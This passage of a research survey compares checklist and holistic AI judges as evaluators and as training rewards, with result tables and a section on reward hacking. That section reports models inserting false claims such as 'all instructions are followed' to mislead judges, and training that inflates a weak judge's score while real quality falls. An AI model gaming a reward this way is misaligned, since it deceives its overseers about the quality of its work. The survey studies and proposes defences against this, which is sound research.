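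The classifiers compared the original and altered answers in three ways. In two versions, they answered one question about which answer was better, with a different layout for the text. In the third, they answered six questions, one for each quality in the judging instructions, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and the researchers averaged the six probabilities. A classifier counted as biased if an alteration clearly changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same request did. The table shows how many of the eight were biased:

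| Alteration | One question, original layout | One question, separate fields | Six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Splitting the judgement had little effect on the bias. Padding lowered the probability that Jev gave to the better answer by 0.16 with one question and 0.17 with six. The two figures were also close for most of the other classifiers.

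Clef, a classifier built on Qwen3.8-27B, was less sensitive to both emotional tone and real faults with six questions than with one. An emotional tone lowered the probability it gave to an answer by 0.28 with one question and by 0.10 with six. When the researchers broke the reasoning in the better answer, that answer's probability fell by 0.93 with one question and by 0.67 with six. Because both effects shrank, the smaller effect of tone doesn't show that Clef had learned to ignore style.

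These results don't show whether instruction checklists stop judges from rewarding length and style. Padding or anger can plausibly affect judgments of several broad qualities at once, such as helpfulness and clarity. They should be much less likely to change a judge's answer about whether a summary has two sentences. The classifiers also compared two answers each time, whereas a checklist judge usually scores one.

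A better test could start with responses to INFOBENCH instructions for which people have already agreed on the correct verdicts. Researchers could add filler or change the tone without altering those verdicts, then ask the same judge for an overall rating, an overall rating after reading the checklist, and a separate verdict on each requirement. If a warmer tone changed the judge's verdict on whether a response contains exactly ten reviews, that would be clear evidence of style bias. Researchers would also need versions in which the filler breaks a length limit, because a judge that ignores filler entirely would miss that failure.

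## What happens when either score is used as a training reward?

Developers use AI judges' scores to train models as well as to measure them. The judge scores a model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning in which the score is the reward. The reward can come from a checklist, a holistic judge or a reward model, which learns from preference data to give a whole response one number.

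### How a score becomes a reward, and why small errors matter

Several of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to one instruction, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge scores each response.
3. The method compares each score with the rest of the group, using $A_i = (r_i - \bar{r}) / \sigma$. Here $r_i$ is the response's score, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation.
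4. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a model writes four sets of hotel reviews, and each meets 7 of the 8 requirements, failing only the one for an even split between positive and negative reviews. One set begins with the false statement that it contains "five positive and five negative reviews", and the judge wrongly answers YES to question 4. That set scores 1 and the other three score 0.875. In step 3 these scores become +1.73 and −0.58, so the model learns only from the judge's mistake. A holistic judge that gave ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 8 would produce the same numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between scores.

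Random errors partly cancel out because they favour a different response each time. An error does more harm if it depends on something the model can repeat, such as the announcement. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, argues that yes/no items at least reduce random errors, because small differences between open-ended ratings can change the ranking of responses in a group.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far repeatable errors can grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Before training, that judge agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83% of requirements and wrongly passed 10%. Every 25 training steps, they examined the requirements the judge had newly started to pass. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed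 with the panel 92% of the time, the share rejected by all three stayed between 15% and 21%.

Some increase is expected with a weak judge. Once a model has learned to meet the requirements it can, a larger share of the remaining points can come only from the judge's mistakes.

### Training on checklists, reward models and overall ratings

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, ran the broadest comparison. They built their checklist reward in five steps:

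1. Four small models answer each of 130,000 real user instructions, which gives responses of varying quality.
2. Qwen2.5-72B reads the instruction and these responses, and writes yes/no questions that cover the ways a response could fail. It gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The model in training writes two responses to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B scores both on every question from 0 to 100, 25 times, and the method averages the scores.
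4. If a program can check a question exactly, its result counts as 0 or 100, and the method averages it with the judge's score. A judge's score of 60 and a pass from the program give 80.
5. The weighted average over all the questions determines which response is better. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.

They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The verdicts are graded scores, so the scoring isn't strictly yes/no.

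The same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also learned from two reward models and from Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist. One version of that judge gave overall scores from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 attempts. Another, based on a method called UltraFeedback, rated four general qualities. These are the results, in percent:

| Source of the reward | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | INFOBENCH | FollowBench, all-pass | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
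|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Overall score, same judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Four general qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

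The IFEval columns give the share of prompts where the response passed a program's check for every requirement. The loose version tidies the response slightly before checking it. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses an AI judge to compare whole responses to general requests.

Checklists were the only reward that raised every score, and they gave the best results on the three instruction-following benchmarks. Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, so the survey by Chen and colleagues goes too far in citing this work as evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models. Skywork was also better at picking the preferred response in existing pairs. On the harder chat section of RewardBench, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. A more accurate judge of general preferences can therefore be a worse training reward for instruction following.

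The row for an overall score from the same judge comes closest to isolating the effect of checklists, but three other things also changed, including the use of programs. Without programs, the checklist-trained model scored 73.8% on FollowBench, still 3.5 points above the model trained on overall scores. These figures need some caution because the paper seems to contain a copying error. It lists identical all-pass rates at three of FollowBench's five levels for the model trained on overall scores and the model trained on the four qualities.

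The checklist judge also produced far more scores, but that probably doesn't explain its advantage on IFEval and INFOBENCH, where results were similar with only three scores per question. For the hotel reviews, three scores per question would mean 27 in total (for eight questions plus a general one that the researchers add to every list), about as many as the 25 overall scores. On FollowBench, using fewer scores made the gains less consistent.

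The third difference is that the checklists were informed by several responses to the instruction, which their writer had seen. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them from the instruction alone, the trained model's FollowBench score was 72.8% instead of 75.3%, and its strict IFEval score was 69.5%, lower than before training. Its INFOBENCH score barely changed, but a poor checklist can evidently cancel much of the benefit of training.

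### One score after reading the checklist, or a sum of verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using the same checklists to compute the reward in two ways. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged each item separately and a formula added up the weighted verdicts. In the other, it read the whole list and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights, such as 1.0 for an essential item and 0.3 for an optional one, can be brittle.

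In a further experiment they varied what the judge saw before giving its single rating. They trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written checklist | 32.0% |
| An AI-written checklist based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
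| A checklist written by doctors | 34.8% |

A checklist alone added 8.1 points, and a reference answer alone added 7.8. A checklist based on a reference answer added 12.0, so the benefits of the two partly overlap, but each adds something the other doesn't. Every row uses one overall rating, so separate verdicts did not contribute to these gains.

Checklists also helped with judges of other sizes. Models trained on ratings given with a checklist scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% without one. The largest gain, 4.7 points, came when the small Qwen-7B was the judge.

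### Partial credit or all or nothing

When a judge rules on each requirement separately, the reward can be the share of requirements met or a single point for meeting them all. He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *AdvancedIF*. The AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 conversations with expert-written checklists and is scored by the all-pass rate.

Llama 4 Maverick was first trained as a dedicated judge, learning to imitate experts' verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its agreement with experts, measured by an F1 score that weights precision and recall equally, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini.

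This judge then supplied the reward for training another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, with these all-pass rates:

| Reward | One-turn instructions | Several turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All or nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of requirements met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

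The paper gives 55.7% as the average in the last row, but that repeats the row's first figure, and the three results average 52.8%. The third row is also odd because partial credit appears to lower the score on one-turn instructions by 11 points and raise it on conversations with several turns by 13. Those two results would fit the pattern in most of the table if they were swapped. The all-or-nothing reward also had the advantage of matching how the benchmark calculates its score.

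Partial credit is useful when a task is hard. A model that meets each of the eight hotel-review requirements half the time, independently, will meet all of them in only 0.4% of its responses. With an all-or-nothing reward, there is a 94% chance that every response in a group of 16 gets zero, in which case the model learns nothing from that group. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes this case for partial credit but warns that it can also reward incomplete responses. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails three requirements earns credit only if the judge misses all three failures.

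### Gains on tests that don't use a checklist

A model trained on checklist scores may do well on a checklist benchmark partly because it has learned what checklist judges accept. Checking responses with programs or answer keys is a more independent test, and the gains measured this way are smaller.

In AdvancedIF, the average score on the benchmark itself rose by 6.7 points, and the score on MultiChallenge, which also uses checklists, rose by 2.9. The IFEval score went from 89.9% to 90.0%, though there was little room for improvement. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist-trained model gained 6.0 points on INFOBENCH but only 0.1 on the strict version of IFEval, which is less than one prompt out of 541. However, every holistic reward they tested lowered the strict score by 2 to 5 points.

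Gunjal and colleagues report that their best checklist method beat a plain overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 7% would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. HealthBench resembles the training reward because it also uses checklists, and GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and testing, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence that the model's answers improved.

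None of these three comparisons includes human ratings of the trained models, but *RARE* (2026) does. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of video scripts, preferring the model trained on changing checklists in 38 and the one trained on fixed checklists in 13. Both models learned from checklists, so the result doesn't show whether checklist or holistic rewards work better.

### Has anyone matched the judge, data and compute?

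None of these studies clearly trains on both kinds of score with the same judge, data and compute. Viswanathan and colleagues come closest, apart from the differences already described. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge and checklists for both of their methods, but separate verdicts take more judge calls than one rating.

Other studies include some of the necessary comparisons. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares its checklist rewards with a baseline of overall ratings from o3-mini. *ActReview* (2026), on training models to write peer reviews, compares a judge that scores fixed general qualities with one that scores requirements written for each case, so both the criteria and the way the judge scores them change. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) keeps the same judge model and replaces a reference answer with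 a checklist, but the judge gives one overall score in both cases.

Developers can also combine the two scores. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a checklist score for the reasoning to a reward model's score for the final answer. To avoid rewarding the same quality twice, the method subtracts the part of the checklist score that the reward model's score already predicts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the combination's win rate against training with the reward model alone was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate across five models. The checklists also added new information, because GPT-4o wrote them from pairs of better and worse responses.

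### How models exploit the reward

Reward hacking is when training raises the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. In early experiments for AdvancedIF, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. When asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, one version followed most jokes with a note explaining which requirements the joke met. Another model, asked for a party invitation with five exclamation marks, repeatedly counted them and rewrote the invitation.

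He et al. added two items to every checklist, which asked whether the response was complete and whether it was free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations. They report that this solved the problem, but they give examples rather than a measured rate. Viswanathan et al. had a similar problem when their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added the general question, which asks whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context.

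In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the problem during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and regularly had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same test responses. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues note that earlier research found the same rise and fall with reward models. Checklists therefore don't remove this weakness of holistic rewards.

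One remedy is to leave out a random part of the checklist at each training step, using the same remaining items for every response in a group. A trick that satisfies one item then raises the reward only in steps that include that item. Leaving out about half of the items raised the average score Sonnet gave to responses late in training by 7 points on science and 2 on medicine. Sonnet also scored with checklists, though, so this test can't detect faults that the lists don't cover.

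Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges with and without checklists, described earlier, does detect such faults. After medical training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won on 86% of prompts when judges had the checklist but lost on 78% when they didn't. Conciseness fell most, by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the checklists' weight was on things a response should contain.

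In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained on one judge's checklist scores also wrote longer responses, after a brief initial drop in length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a length penalty to limit this. Responses longer than 4,096 tokens lose reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. The penalty does not apply to padding in responses under 4,096 tokens.

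A checklist can also reward a false answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write checklists for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question called for an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents gave no such figure and reported no trials on preventing infection. Claude Sonnet's checklist treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

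This test used Claude Opus 5, without further training, in place of a model that had learned to exploit the reward. Claude read each checklist and wrote an answer designed to score well. The checklist failed if an answer with unsupported claims scored at least as high as an honest one. This happened on 8% of 150 questions with the best checklist writer and 26% with the worst. On the 45 hardest questions, checklists based on a prepared account of what an honest answer may claim never failed. The test didn't include a holistic judge, so the results don't show which kind of reward is easier to exploit.

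The failure rate also depends heavily on which model checks for unsupported claims. For one set of 45 answers, with the checklists and scores unchanged, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.
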